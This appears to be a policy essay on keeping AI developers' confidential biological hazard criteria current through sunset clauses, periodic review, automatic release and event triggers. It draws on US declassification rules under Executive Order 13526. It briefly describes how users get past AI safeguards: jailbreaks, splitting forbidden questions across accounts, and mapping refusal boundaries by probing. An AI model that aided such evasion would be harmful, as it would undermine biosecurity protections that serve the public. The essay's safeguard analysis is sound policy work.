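# Sunset Clauses and Mandatory Periodic Review of Confidential Biological Hazard Criteria

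## What confidential hazard criteria are and why they go out of date

Hazard criteria are the rules an artificial intelligence (AI) developer uses to decide which biological content or requests to restrict. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer the public large language models, which answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The biology that such a model can explain to a student or a vaccine researcher could also help someone make a weapon, so the developers restrict some of it. They publish a general outline of their criteria but largely withhold the detailed text, which specifies which organisms, techniques and kinds of question are allowed or restricted. Criteria are confidential when the public cannot read that detailed text.

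Confidential hazard criteria go out of date as scientists find new pathogens and develop new vaccines, as facts once hard to find appear in textbooks, and as AI models become more capable. Governments have faced the same problem with classified documents and official lists of dangerous organisms, and have attached timing rules to them. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. A mandatory periodic review requires officials to re-examine a rule at set intervals while it stays in force. Whether such measures would suit an AI developer depends first on what the confidential criteria are and what makes them wrong.

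### Where the criteria sit in an AI system

Developers restrict biology at several points, and each point needs its own version of the criteria. The earliest is the training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey of safeguards by an association of large AI developers, describes keyword filters and automated classifiers that remove documents on subjects such as weaponisation before training begins. Some evidence suggests that filtering reduces what a model can do. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites Evo 2, a model trained on genomes rather than text. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), and the model did poorly on tasks concerning viruses that infect humans. Its predictions improved when researchers later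 trained it on some sequences from such viruses. A filter therefore works only while people cannot get the excluded data. It is also slow to change, because a developer who wants to restore or remove a subject after training must retrain the model or try to patch it.

In refusal training, the developer gives the model sample requests paired with the desired answers, including refusals, and then reinforces the pattern with ratings from people or another AI system. The criteria are implicit in the choice of samples. The training changes the model's behaviour but leaves its underlying knowledge in place, so users can sometimes get around it with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to make the model drop its restrictions.

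The closest thing to a written code is the set of rules behind the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks or reroutes the restricted ones. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built one. Its staff first sorted uses of the models into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and a middle group that might be legitimate but also bears on the weapons scenarios that worry the company. They called the result a constitution. They used it to generate artificial requests and answers of each kind, then trained the classifier on those examples. Changing the rules later requires much the same process, with new text, examples, training and tests, though the main model can stay as it is.

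Someone may split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts or spread the parts over several accounts. Checks on single messages cannot catch this, so developers can hope to detect it only through account monitoring, which studies patterns of use over time. Developers can also give vetted users a model with fewer biological restrictions, an arrangement called trusted access, so the criteria determine who may ask as well as what they may ask. When granting these exemptions in 2025, Anthropic looked for a legitimate organisation, basic security measures and a history of following its usage policy.

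The layers can become inconsistent. If a developer filters an organism out of the training data and removes it from the classifier's rules two years later, the system will let questions about it through but answer them badly.

### What developers publish and what they withhold

The public can read mostly the top of this structure, which consists of usage policies and capability thresholds. Usage policies forbid help with biological weapons in general terms. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, defines capability thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as levels of AI capability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 threshold, for instance, covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Harmonizing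 AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) objects that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A threshold doesn't determine how to answer a particular user's question. Applying one takes much more detailed guidance, as the scheme that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data shows. They define five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest holds the vast majority of biological data and carries no restriction, and the highest holds data on enhanced variants of viruses with pandemic potential. The definitions run to more than a page, yet they still ask policymakers and scientists to write technical documents that turn the definitions into classifications people can readily apply. In an AI company, the confidential criteria are documents of this kind.

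The argument for withholding the criteria is that a precise list of dangers would help someone who wants to cause harm. They could learn which agents and steps experts fear most, and where the boundary runs, then word a request to stay just inside it. Anthropic declined to name the weapons scenarios it had prioritised, for fear of making attempts more likely. Researchers outside the companies take similar care. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of which biological requests models refuse, reports that most models freely answered requests on one high-risk topic, but withholds the name of that topic.

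Secrecy can be partial and time-limited. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* concerns test results rather than refusal rules, but the same reasoning applies to both. It proposes giving the public general methods and headline findings, keeping full threat models within trusted networks of officials and researchers, and sharing specific weaknesses in a model only with the parties who must act on them. The Forum suggests sharing those weaknesses more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a preset time such as twelve months.

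A microbiologist whose question the system refuses under confidential criteria cannot tell whether the rule covers it on purpose, the classifier misread it, or the rule rests on an outdated fact. Nor can they cite the rule to contest it. Outside specialists would probably be the first to notice an obsolete entry in a public list, but they do not see a confidential one. A developer can consult some of them privately, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company did so when it rewrote the classifier rules for its model Claude Fable 5. However, the developer chooses whom to ask and when. Without public readers to send in corrections, a confidential list improves only when its owner decides to review it, which is the main reason for a rule about when the owner must do so.

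The secrecy is also imperfect, because each refusal reveals a little about where the boundary lies. A patient user can map part of it by trial and error, though account monitoring may detect the repeated probing.

### Overblocking and missed hazards

Overblocking means restricting harmless or useful biology because the criteria are too broad. Each case is called a false positive. A missed hazard is a false negative, in which dangerous content gets through because the criteria are too narrow or too old.

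Outdated rules cause only some wrong refusals. A classifier may also misclassify a request that the written criteria handle correctly, and reviewing the criteria will not fix that. Some overblocking is deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign but that its classifier blocks anyway. Mandatory review can help most with margins whose original reasons no longer apply and with rules based on facts that have since changed.

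Developers also discover the two errors in different ways. Users notice overblocking at once, and developers collect their complaints. When the system misses a hazard, the user gets what they asked for and doesn't complain, so developers have to look for these misses. They hire experts to attack the system, pay rewards for reported jailbreaks, and run slower but stronger checks on past conversations.

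Anthropic accepted a high rate of false positives for Fable 5 because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. That priority is reasonable, but overblocking also harms safety. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, so their individual requests can look much like misuse. A developer that blocks all such requests also slows work on defences. It is hard for outsiders to tell how well any company strikes this balance. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards are effective, and asks developers to report false-positive rates on benign prompts.

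### Four causes of drift

Sound criteria can go out of date when a new agent or method appears. A list of named viruses finished in 2018 could not have included the virus that causes COVID-19. Drafters can partly guard against new agents by describing families and properties instead of names, as Bloomfield and colleagues do. New methods are harder to foresee. The Biosecurity Data Levels are based on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are particularly important, more so than genetic sequences alone, in giving a model dangerous abilities. Their authors concede that the levels will need revision if models learn to generalise well enough from sequences. Marshall and colleagues likewise expect to review their own categories periodically as new risks emerge. Criteria that have gone out of date in this way let hazards through until someone widens them.

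A new vaccine or treatment usually strengthens the case for narrower criteria. A developer might restrict detailed discussion of a virus partly because doctors can do little for the people it infects. Once regulators license an effective vaccine and health services stock it, misuse of the restricted answers would do less harm, but researchers would still lose as much from the block. Regulators do shorten public lists. In the US, they have removed Brucella, bacteria that chiefly infect livestock, from the list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to human, animal or plant health.

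A new vaccine can call for deleting one item from the criteria and adding another. Bloomfield and colleagues count resistance to medical countermeasures among the properties whose data need protection, so knowledge of how a virus might escape the new vaccine would need protection too. The benefits of sharing data can also change. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their data restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, because rapid sharing then does so much for public health.

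Restricted information also becomes widely available. A technique that appears in a single specialist paper may be in standard textbooks ten years later, and refusing to explain it then inconveniences students and hinders no one else. Anthropic applied similar reasoning in 2025 and did not design its protections to stop users from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent. The experts it consulted thought most of the risk came from extended help with long, failure-prone processes. Wide availability is therefore not always enough reason to delete a criterion, because a reader who could find every fact in a library may still need help putting the facts together and correcting mistakes.

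It is less clear whether an answer from a rival's model should count as "available". The Frontier Model Forum accepts that one developer's safeguards may become obsolete once others train equally capable models without any. Something similar already exists among less capable models. Marshall and colleagues found one freely downloadable model that answered about 95 per cent of the requests they think should be refused to general users. But a weaker model's answer may be much less useful, and Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company relaxes its conditions, the others come under pressure to match it. The sensible test is probably whether help of the same quality is already easy to get, and if it is, the criteria should be narrowed.

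Finally, help that was harmless from a weaker model can become hazardous from a more capable one. If someone asks why an ordinary laboratory procedure keeps failing, a weak model's advice may be no better than a web search, while advice on the same question from a model that outperforms specialists might rescue the project. For this reason, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. It has since narrowed the block, but the system still sends requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, Opus 5.

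Criteria can also go out of date when concern shifts to a different kind of user. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of one of Anthropic's strongest models, reports that the company already assumes several of its models can significantly help novices with known weapons, and now examines whether they could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. Criteria written with novices in mind may omit the help that an expert would value. Criteria can also become outdated without any change to the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps, with specialised biological software may produce capabilities that tests of either one alone would not reveal. The criteria have to expand to cover these changes, as they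 do for new biological agents and methods.

Keeping criteria current means removing entries as well as adding them, often in the same revision. Additions readily find sponsors because the launch of a stronger model or a worrying test result draws attention to the need for them. Removals are harder to sponsor because someone has to vouch that a restriction is no longer needed and take the blame if that proves wrong. Reform proposals can also give more attention to tightening restrictions than to easing them. GovAI, for example, wants developers to specify how safeguards strengthen as models give more help to misusers, but leaves the easing of restrictions mainly to trusted access for vetted researchers. A removal may also need to be reversed. A developer might drop a technique from the criteria because every textbook now explains it, then have to restore it two years later because a new model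 can do things with it that no reader of the textbook could.

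## Expiry, review duties, automatic release and event triggers compared

Few people want to vouch that a restriction is no longer needed. A developer could get around this with a sunset clause, which gives each entry in its criteria an end date, so that staff who want to keep an entry have to ask for it. A developer could instead require itself to review the entries at intervals, to publish their text after a fixed number of years, or to revise them whenever a named event occurs. These four rules differ most in what happens when nobody acts.

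### The four rules

A sunset clause can end a power or a whole statute as well as a single restriction. Legal scholars call a statute with such a clause temporary legislation. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that it differs formally from a permanent statute only in its default. It ends unless the legislature extends it, while a permanent statute continues unless the legislature repeals it. Gersen thinks this small difference matters a great deal because getting anything passed takes so much effort.

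A mandatory periodic review leaves the rule in force while officials re-examine it. *Periodic Retrospective Review* (2021), guidance from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), describes two ways to set the dates. An agency can fix a schedule, such as every ten years, or it can set only the first date and choose the next at the end of each review, adjusting the interval with experience. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University found more than 40 US statutes that require periodic reviews. Their article in The Regulatory Review, *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), reports that agencies comply inconsistently, and are more likely to comply when the law specifies a number of years than when it only says "periodically".

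Agencies reviewing a rule under section 610 of the US Regulatory Flexibility Act decide whether to continue it without change, amend it or rescind it (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely*, 2021). The option to amend makes a review more versatile than an expiry date, because an amendment can widen a rule as well as narrow it. But section 610 exists to lighten burdens on small businesses. *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021) lists the matters agencies must consider under it, including continued need, complaints, complexity, overlap with other rules and changes in technology. None of these directly addresses what the rule has failed to cover. A review duty for hazard criteria would have to include a search for such gaps, or reviewers would mostly look for things to delete.

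Automatic declassification ends official secrecy on a set date without a fresh decision, unless an exemption applies. Executive Order 13526 contains the main US example. An AI developer could do the equivalent by publishing the text of a criterion after a fixed number of years, which would leave the restriction in force.

An event trigger is a named event that requires a revision regardless of the review schedule. The drafters also need to specify which changes don't count and who has the burden of proof. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper that compares aviation certification with AI governance, offers DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, as a model. The standard defines which changes to a tool require fresh approval, and the applicant, rather than the certifier, has to prove that a change is harmless. A developer could likewise specify that launching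 a more capable model requires a revision but changing the chat interface does not, and require staff who want to skip a revision to prove that the change is harmless.

Some laws go further and adjust automatically, such as US tax provisions that are indexed to inflation. In *Dynamic Legislation*, Kysar (2019) distinguishes these from laws that prompt Congress to act, as sunset dates do. She finds self-adjustment most promising where drafters have a numerical index to use. No index shows whether a new vaccine has made a particular answer safe to give, so an event trigger for hazard criteria has to prompt a human decision.

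| Timing rule | What sets it off | Default if nobody acts | Who must justify what | Which error it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A set date | The restriction ends | Whoever wants to keep the entry must justify renewal | Overblocking only |
| Mandatory periodic review | A set interval | The entry stays, and the developer has broken its duty | Reviewers must give reasons for keeping, changing or deleting the entry | Both, if reviewers also look for omissions |
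| Automatic declassification | A set date | The text becomes public and the restriction stays | Whoever wants further secrecy must show that an exemption applies | Neither directly, though outsiders can then report both |
| Event trigger | A named occurrence | The entry stays, and the developer has broken its duty | The developer must revise, or show that the event does not count | Both, if someone named the event and notices it |

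Under a sunset clause, a statute lapses by force of law unless renewed, but a safety classifier keeps blocking whatever its developer trained it to block. When an entry in the criteria expires, someone still has to retrain the classifier or switch off part of it. Unless the developer prepares that change in advance, doing nothing on the expiry date keeps the restriction in place.

### Three things that can end

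"This rule expires after five years" could mean that users may then ask about the content, that the public may read the criterion, or that the developer can no longer keep any criteria secret. Governments have experience with all three, but under different timing rules.

Reviews of control lists, the official lists of regulated agents and technologies, consider what should be restricted. When US regulators removed *Brucella* from the list of select agents, they lifted controls on the bacteria. The list was already public, so the record of such reviews is evidence of how well experts keep restrictions current in the open, but much weaker evidence of how well they would do so in private.

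Automatic declassification, which concerns secrecy, mostly applies to old records, whereas a developer may still be using a criterion every day when its release date arrives. Releasing the criterion then would reveal what the system will continue to refuse, as well as the kind of past official thinking found in an old file.

Most statutory sunsets concern authority. Gersen defines temporary statutes as those with a clause "terminating legal authority on a specified future date". If a power to collect intelligence lapses, officials must stop collecting under it, but the files they already hold don't become public. The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization* describes a proposal by Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker to use such deadlines much more widely. They argue that agencies now stretch ageing statutes to fit new problems and that regular expiry would give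 Congress a reason to update them.

A sunset clause is harder to apply to an AI developer because a private company generally needs no legal permission to withhold its detailed refusal rules. A legislature would first have to create a permission that could expire, perhaps by requiring developers to publish their criteria and then granting them a temporary exemption.

The effects of a sunset law also depend on what it applies to. Early US state sunset laws mostly applied to whole agencies. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, published by the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, suggests that these laws probably brought one-time gains, after which agencies learned how to survive a review and the process became routine. The institute regards expiry dates on individual regulations as a separate tool that should be assessed on its own. An expiry date on one entry in a list of hazards is more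 like an expiry date on a regulation than a deadline for abolishing an agency.

### Why expiry only removes

A sunset clause can remove an outdated restriction from the criteria, but however short its period, it cannot add a restriction for a hazard the criteria missed. Expiry can tighten the system only when it applies to a permission. If a developer blocks a whole field and lists exceptions, the block applies again when an exception lapses. Similarly, a vetted user whose trusted access expires returns to the ordinary restrictions. In both cases, expiry only restores a restriction that someone had already written.

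An invented example shows how the four rules deal with each error. Suppose a developer adopts new criteria in January 2027. One entry restricts detailed questions about growing the Marlow virus, a livestock virus that can infect people and has no vaccine. In March 2028 regulators license a good vaccine and health services stock it, which makes the entry outdated. That same month a laboratory publishes a technique, not covered by any entry in the criteria, that makes a difficult step in weapons work much easier.

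Under a two-year sunset clause, the Marlow entry lapses in January 2029, after ten months of needless blocking, unless someone renews it out of habit. It would lapse on the same day even if the vaccine had failed, and the system would then give dangerous answers. The new technique stays unrestricted because no entry covers it. Staff discussing renewals might hear of it and write an entry for it, but the clause does not require such a review.

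A two-yearly review also begins in January 2029. If reviewers check the medical news, they will delete the Marlow entry, and if they search the recent literature, they will add one for the technique. Neither change will affect users until the developer has retrained and tested the classifier. This delay is part of the processing lag, the time between the start of a review and the day its result takes effect. If staff skip the review, both errors remain.

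Automatic release after ten years would make the Marlow entry public in January 2037. Vaccine makers could then point out that the entry had been obsolete for almost nine years, but the release rule would not require the developer to act on this. If the developer published the whole list, everyone, including people who want to cause harm, could also see that it had no entry for the technique. A developer should therefore search for gaps before releasing a list it still uses.

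An event trigger can work faster. If the developer has named the licensing of a vaccine as a trigger, it must revise the Marlow entry in March 2028, ten months before the review or the expiry date. The technique is harder for a trigger to catch because nobody foresaw it. If the developer has also named the launch of a stronger model as a trigger, and launches one in September 2028, the staff revising the criteria have a chance to find the gap. Otherwise the gap stays open. A review date is slower but doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the event, which is a good reason to have both.

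### Who should have to make the case

The main argument for sunset clauses is that they require whoever wants to keep a rule to justify renewing it. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* applies this argument to presidential powers. Courts defer to the President on security, Congress is timid and much of the evidence is secret, so a power can outlive its purpose. With a sunset clause, the Executive has to justify keeping the power, and a simple majority of Congress can end it by declining to renew. A similar imbalance exists between a developer and a researcher whose question its system refuses under a confidential criterion, so it seems fair to ask the developer to justify keeping the criterion.

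Gersen also argues that people who reconsider a rule some years later know at least as much as those who wrote it, and usually more, so their decision is more likely to be right if they use what they have learned. The gain is largest when the first decision was a guess, as it often is with new risks. People tend to overestimate these risks when they are vivid or catastrophic. A temporary rule lets legislators respond at once without committing themselves for decades. Gersen admits that people may also have underestimated the danger before it became visible, in which case the strict response was correct and should be renewed.

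He also considers the objection that it must cost more to pass a law twice than once. Let *P* be the cost of passing a permanent law, *T* the cost of passing a temporary one, and *R* the cost of renewing it after *k* years. Future costs count for less, so he multiplies *R* by a discount factor δ for each year of delay. Leaving aside the cost of defending the law between votes, the temporary law is cheaper if

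*T* + δ<sup>*k*</sup>*R* < *P*.

With invented figures of 10 for *P*, 6 each for *T* and *R*, 0.9 for δ and 3 for *k*, the temporary law costs about 10.4, slightly more than the permanent one. But its supporters may spend less on defending it in the meantime, because opponents can wait for it to expire. Gersen concludes that neither form is always cheaper. A company's costs are different because it can renew an unchanged entry without retraining anything. This saves money, but it also makes it easier to renew entries without thinking about them.

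In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) opposes most temporary legislation. She argues that lawmakers can rarely tell how long a law should last or which parts should expire, and that repeated deadlines let lawmakers extract favours from interest groups and leave people unable to plan. Much of her evidence comes from tax cuts, where members of Congress used expiry dates to make laws look cheaper. She accepts that her objections are weaker for emergency and experimental measures, which probably include rules written in haste for a new AI model.

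Her more troubling point for AI developers is that Congress enforces its own procedures and evades them when it wants to. A company that sets its own expiry dates can extend them just as easily, without a public vote. Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year limit on US military funding partly because each renewal would give the opposition a chance to alert the public, which confidential criteria don't allow. The burden of renewal shifts only if the team that wants to keep an entry has to persuade someone else, such as a separate committee or an outside reviewer.

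Even a separate committee may renew almost everything. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on the permanent policy that would apply if it expired, and on whether key legislators would accept that policy. If removing a doubtful entry would allow unrestricted answers about a feared virus, a cautious committee will keep the entry. Its renewal would then be weak evidence of its merits. Renewal can still bring changes, though. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours sunset reviews, reports that several US states kept most of the statutes and agencies they reviewed but modified many of them.

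The strongest reason for caution about automatic expiry is that a sound restriction disappears if staff overlook a deadline, and in biology the harm could far exceed that of a few more months of overblocking. By Gersen's own reasoning, a permanent rule is better where the first decision was probably right. A sunset clause therefore suits the deliberate safety margin around the criteria better than it suits the core entries on pandemic weapons.

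A review duty avoids accidental lapses, but those bound by it can ignore it. Bennear and Wiener note that reviews take staff away from other work and may embarrass an agency by reopening its earlier judgements. HHS had this problem with the reviews required by section 610. According to the Mercatus Center, the department could identify only three regulations in a decade that it had finalised in response to such reviews, and it estimated that 85 per cent of its regulations from before 1990 had never been edited. Congress allowed people to sue over missed reviews, but a speaker in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Sundown for the SUNSET Rule?* says almost nobody has.

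HHS's 2021 rule combined the two approaches, so that a regulation would expire if the department failed to review it. In a later proposal, the department argued that the reviews would take too much staff time. The Mercatus Center replied that HHS had not seriously considered other ways of meeting its duty. Whatever its merits for ordinary regulation, expiry is a poor penalty for failing to review hazard criteria, because the public would lose the protection if a developer neglected its reviews.

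### When the restriction and the secrecy should end separately

Some content should stay restricted even though the developer could safely publish the criterion that restricts it. One example is a rule against helping anyone make a pandemic virus spread more easily. Any informed reader would guess that this rule exists, so publishing it would reveal little, and a researcher whose question the system refused could cite it in a complaint. Automatic release suits this case because it ends the secrecy but keeps the restriction, whereas a sunset clause on the whole entry would end both. The select agent list already works this way, since anyone can read it and the agents on it remain regulated. The developer would still have to withhold the worked examples that train the classifier, because they reveal much more about where the boundary lies.

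The reverse can happen when a developer lifts a restriction. Suppose the old Marlow entry named the laboratory steps that experts considered hardest, and the same steps apply to a related virus with no vaccine. Questions about the Marlow virus are now acceptable, but the old wording would still guide someone who wanted to misuse its relative. The developer can announce the change without releasing the text. Users will notice the new answers even without an announcement, and anyone who kept a record of past refusals could reconstruct part of the old boundary.

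A release date would do harm here unless someone claimed an exemption in time, and whoever ruled on the exemption would need to check the related entries as well as the obsolete one. The danger would be greater if the developer's authority to keep criteria secret expired, because the developer might have to publish all its old wording at once. Each entry therefore needs one date for the restriction and another for the secrecy of its text, and extending either date should require its own reasons.

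## Automatic declassification under Executive Order 13526

Since 1995, the US government has had a rule that releases old secrets on a set date, even if nobody has reviewed them. The current version is *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Barack Obama issued and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) at the National Archives oversees. An executive order is an instruction from the President to government agencies, so a later President can change it without Congress. This one applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it would not normally cover a private AI developer's hazard criteria. However, it shows what happens when secrecy is supposed to end on a set date but the people who hold the secrets are reluctant to release them.

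### From the first date to the last

An official who classifies information must set a date or event for its declassification, based on how long it is likely to remain sensitive. At that point, the information is declassified without a new decision. If the official can't settle on an earlier date, the default is ten years, but they may choose up to 25 years if the information is sensitive enough.

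The 2003 *Amendment to EO 12958* required only that officials "attempt to establish" a date or event for declassification. The 2009 order removes "attempt" and bans indefinite classification. The White House's *21st Century Government* described the ban as a first. Old records marked as indefinitely classified, or with no declassification instructions, now fall under the order's general release rules.

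Most classified documents come from people who never make this choice. Staff who summarise or reuse secret material copy the markings from their sources or from a classification guide, which lists the items on a subject that are secret, at what level and for how long. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) gives figures for 2017, the last year for which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) reported them. Officials made 58,501 original classification decisions that year, while staff made 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original. When a new document draws on several sources, the writer must carry over the longest period of secrecy among them. One paragraph from a source with a 25-year date can therefore delay the declassification of a document whose other sources had ten-year dates. ISOO's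 *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) says that inspectors found errors in 34 per cent of the 161 classified documents they checked. The most common error was a missing list of sources, but some documents had the wrong duration.

A second rule declassifies records of permanent historical value on 31 December of the year in which they turn 25, "whether or not the records have been reviewed". A memo from March 2001, for example, is due for declassification on 31 December 2026. Agencies can keep some information classified longer under an exemption, but exempt records have further release dates at 50 and 75 years.

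Records without permanent historical value normally stay classified until the agency destroys them on schedule. An AI developer that promised to publish its criteria after a fixed period could similarly avoid publishing them by deleting old versions, so a release rule would also have to require developers to keep those versions.

Some provisions delay the 25-year date. Agencies may treat a group of related files as one block if its records span no more than ten years, and the 25 years for the whole block are counted from the date of the newest record. The oldest record in the block can then stay classified for about 35 years. An agency may also take up to five more years for records on film, tape or other media that are hard to review, and up to three years for records it discovers it accidentally failed to review.

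### How an agency obtains an exemption

The order lists nine grounds for keeping information secret beyond 25 years. They include protecting human intelligence sources, codes, current war plans and relations with foreign governments, as well as preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. An agency head who wants to use one must notify ISOO's director at least a year before the release date. The notice must describe the information in detail, explain why it must stay secret, and propose either a new release date or a specific, independently verifiable event after which it will be released.

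The director passes the proposal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several departments. The Panel can approve the exemption, reject it or set an earlier release date. An agency head who disagrees can appeal to the President, and the information stays classified during the appeal. An agency can also propose an exemption for a whole series of files if nearly everything in it meets one of the nine grounds.

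Agencies submit declassification guides that describe the items they want to protect. Once the Panel has approved a guide, the agency's reviewers apply it to individual records, so the Panel doesn't rule on every old document. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-04* (2026) has separate entries for the 32 departments, agencies, offices and military commands that held exemptions on 3 August 2026. The Army and Navy may use all nine grounds at 25 years, while the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints US banknotes, may use one. Agencies must justify each item again at each stage, and the tests become stricter. Only six of the 32 hold any exemption at 75 years.

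### Weapons of mass destruction

When officials classify information, they normally have to choose a release date within 25 years. They may exceed that limit only for information that would clearly reveal "key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction" or the identity of a human source.

At 25 years the test is much broader. An agency may exempt any specific information that would help someone develop, produce or use such a weapon. At 50 years the standing exemption shrinks to key design concepts, and an agency that wants to protect other weapons information must show that the case is extraordinary. At 75 years even the design concepts become public unless an agency proposes a further exemption and the Panel formally approves it. The entries in the ISOO notice show how far this narrows the field:

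| Age of the record | What an agency may keep secret on weapons grounds | Entries with this exemption, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | Information that would help someone develop, produce or use a weapon of mass destruction | 20 |
| 50 years | Key design concepts | 19 |
| 50 years | Other specific weapons information, in extraordinary cases | 9 |
| 75 years | Specific weapons information approved again by the Panel | 2 |

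The two bodies in the last row are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Most agencies with a weapons exemption at 25 years have none at 75. The table counts organisations rather than documents, so it doesn't show how much weapons information stays secret.

The exemption for key design concepts includes biological weapons. Under the notice, an agency that finds a possible design concept in a 50-year-old record but lacks the expertise to assess it must consult the Army on chemical and biological weapons or the Department of Energy on nuclear ones. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. A design record from that year passed its 50-year date at the end of 2019. If the exemption covers the record, its next date, at 75 years, is the end of 2044.

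The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 separately protects much nuclear information as Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use to generate energy. It is secret from the moment someone creates it, without an official having to classify it, and stays secret until officials decide to release it. The Act also governs the confusingly named Formerly Restricted Data, which mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. Executive Order 13526 leaves both categories to the Act, so its automatic declassification dates don't apply to them.

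Classified information about biological weapons falls under the order, so its secrecy ends automatically unless an agency obtains an exemption. The Atomic Energy Act keeps the information it covers secret unless officials decide to declassify it, but biology has no equivalent law.

### What the weapons rules imply for biological criteria

The order gives little support to a rule that would publish all biological hazard criteria on one date. It was meant to end indefinite secrecy, yet it exempts information that would help someone build a weapon. A developer who copied the order faithfully would have to write a similar exception, and many of the most detailed entries in its criteria would qualify. For example, an entry that named the hardest laboratory step in producing a virus could well help someone trying to produce it. But the order offers no precedent for keeping such an entry secret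 forever without further argument, since even the key design concepts of a biological weapon need fresh approval to stay classified beyond 75 years.

The phrase "key design concepts" would be harder to apply to biology than to nuclear weapons, which have designs that an expert can point to on a drawing. The biological help that most worried Anthropic's experts, such as advice on why a culture keeps dying, could be valuable to a weapon maker without being a design concept in any ordinary sense. A developer that used the order's 50-year test would probably release some entries that still mattered, so it would need a definition written for biological work.

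A list of hazard criteria shows which facts experts consider most dangerous, even if every fact in it is already public. The order handles this problem fairly well by allowing officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something the separate items don't. A developer could use the same test when deciding what to publish. It might release an entry about one well-known virus but withhold a table that ranked 50 laboratory techniques by how much they would help an attacker.

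In exceptional cases, the order also allows an agency head to declassify information that still qualifies for secrecy because the public interest in releasing it outweighs the damage. A developer could face a similar case during an outbreak if doctors or vaccine makers needed to know exactly what its system would refuse to discuss.

The order's time limits fit less well. Even the ten-year default would come much too late to correct the Marlow virus entry from the earlier example, and the 25-year rule would keep its text secret until the end of 2052. Either date would mainly help someone studying how the company had made its decisions. A shorter period would help with correction but would more often expose rules the system still used.

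### Deadlines, pages and referrals since 1995

Automatic declassification began with Executive Order 12958, which President Bill Clinton signed in April 1995. The order gave agencies five years to prepare for the first release of 25-year-old records. In 1999 Clinton moved the deadline from April 2000 to October 2001 and gave agencies longer for some records. In 2003 President George W. Bush moved the general deadline again, to 31 December 2006, more than six years after the original date. James David reports in *Can We Finally See Those Records?* that later orders also created new grounds for exemption.

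In *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (2007), David found that in the early years agencies were finally reviewing records that had long sat in vaults and declassifying a fairly large share of them. But few of the high-level records had reached the public when he wrote the later article. A page count would not show this difference, because a page of routine supply orders counts as much as a page of advice to the President.

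In fiscal 2016, US agencies reviewed 102.2 million pages for declassification and declassified 43.9 million, or 43 per cent. The other 58.3 million stayed secret for now. These figures don't show whether the reviewers were too cautious. Releasing the withheld pages without review would have done serious damage if most contained real secrets, but if most were harmless, the reviewers wasted a great deal of effort and kept history from the public for no reason. Finding out would require an independent check of a sample of the withheld pages.

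The 43.9 million pages still count in the deadline's favour. Agencies had little reason to open these files before 1995, and David credits the programme with getting them to do so. An AI developer would benefit similarly from a deadline that made staff look at old entries, even if they kept many of them secret.

Much of the delay comes from referrals. A State Department file may contain information from the CIA and the Army, and each agency reviews its own part. Under the order, an agency has one year to decide after the National Declassification Center, a unit of the National Archives, refers a record to it. If the agency does not respond in time, its information in the record is declassified. The limit is three years for referrals from certain other central facilities.

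If an agency doesn't act on a referred record within a year, its information in that record is automatically declassified. The year starts only when the National Declassification Center sends the referral, and the Center decides when to do that according to its own priorities. A record can therefore pass its 25th year and wait in a queue before the year begins. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for more disclosure, calls the referral system the main bottleneck in releasing historical records. The National Archives can't declassify records that belong to other agencies, so it has to send them back, and the agency that receives one may refer parts of it to several more. The institute reports that releases can stall for decades, and it wants Congress to let the Archives itself declassify old records in its custody.

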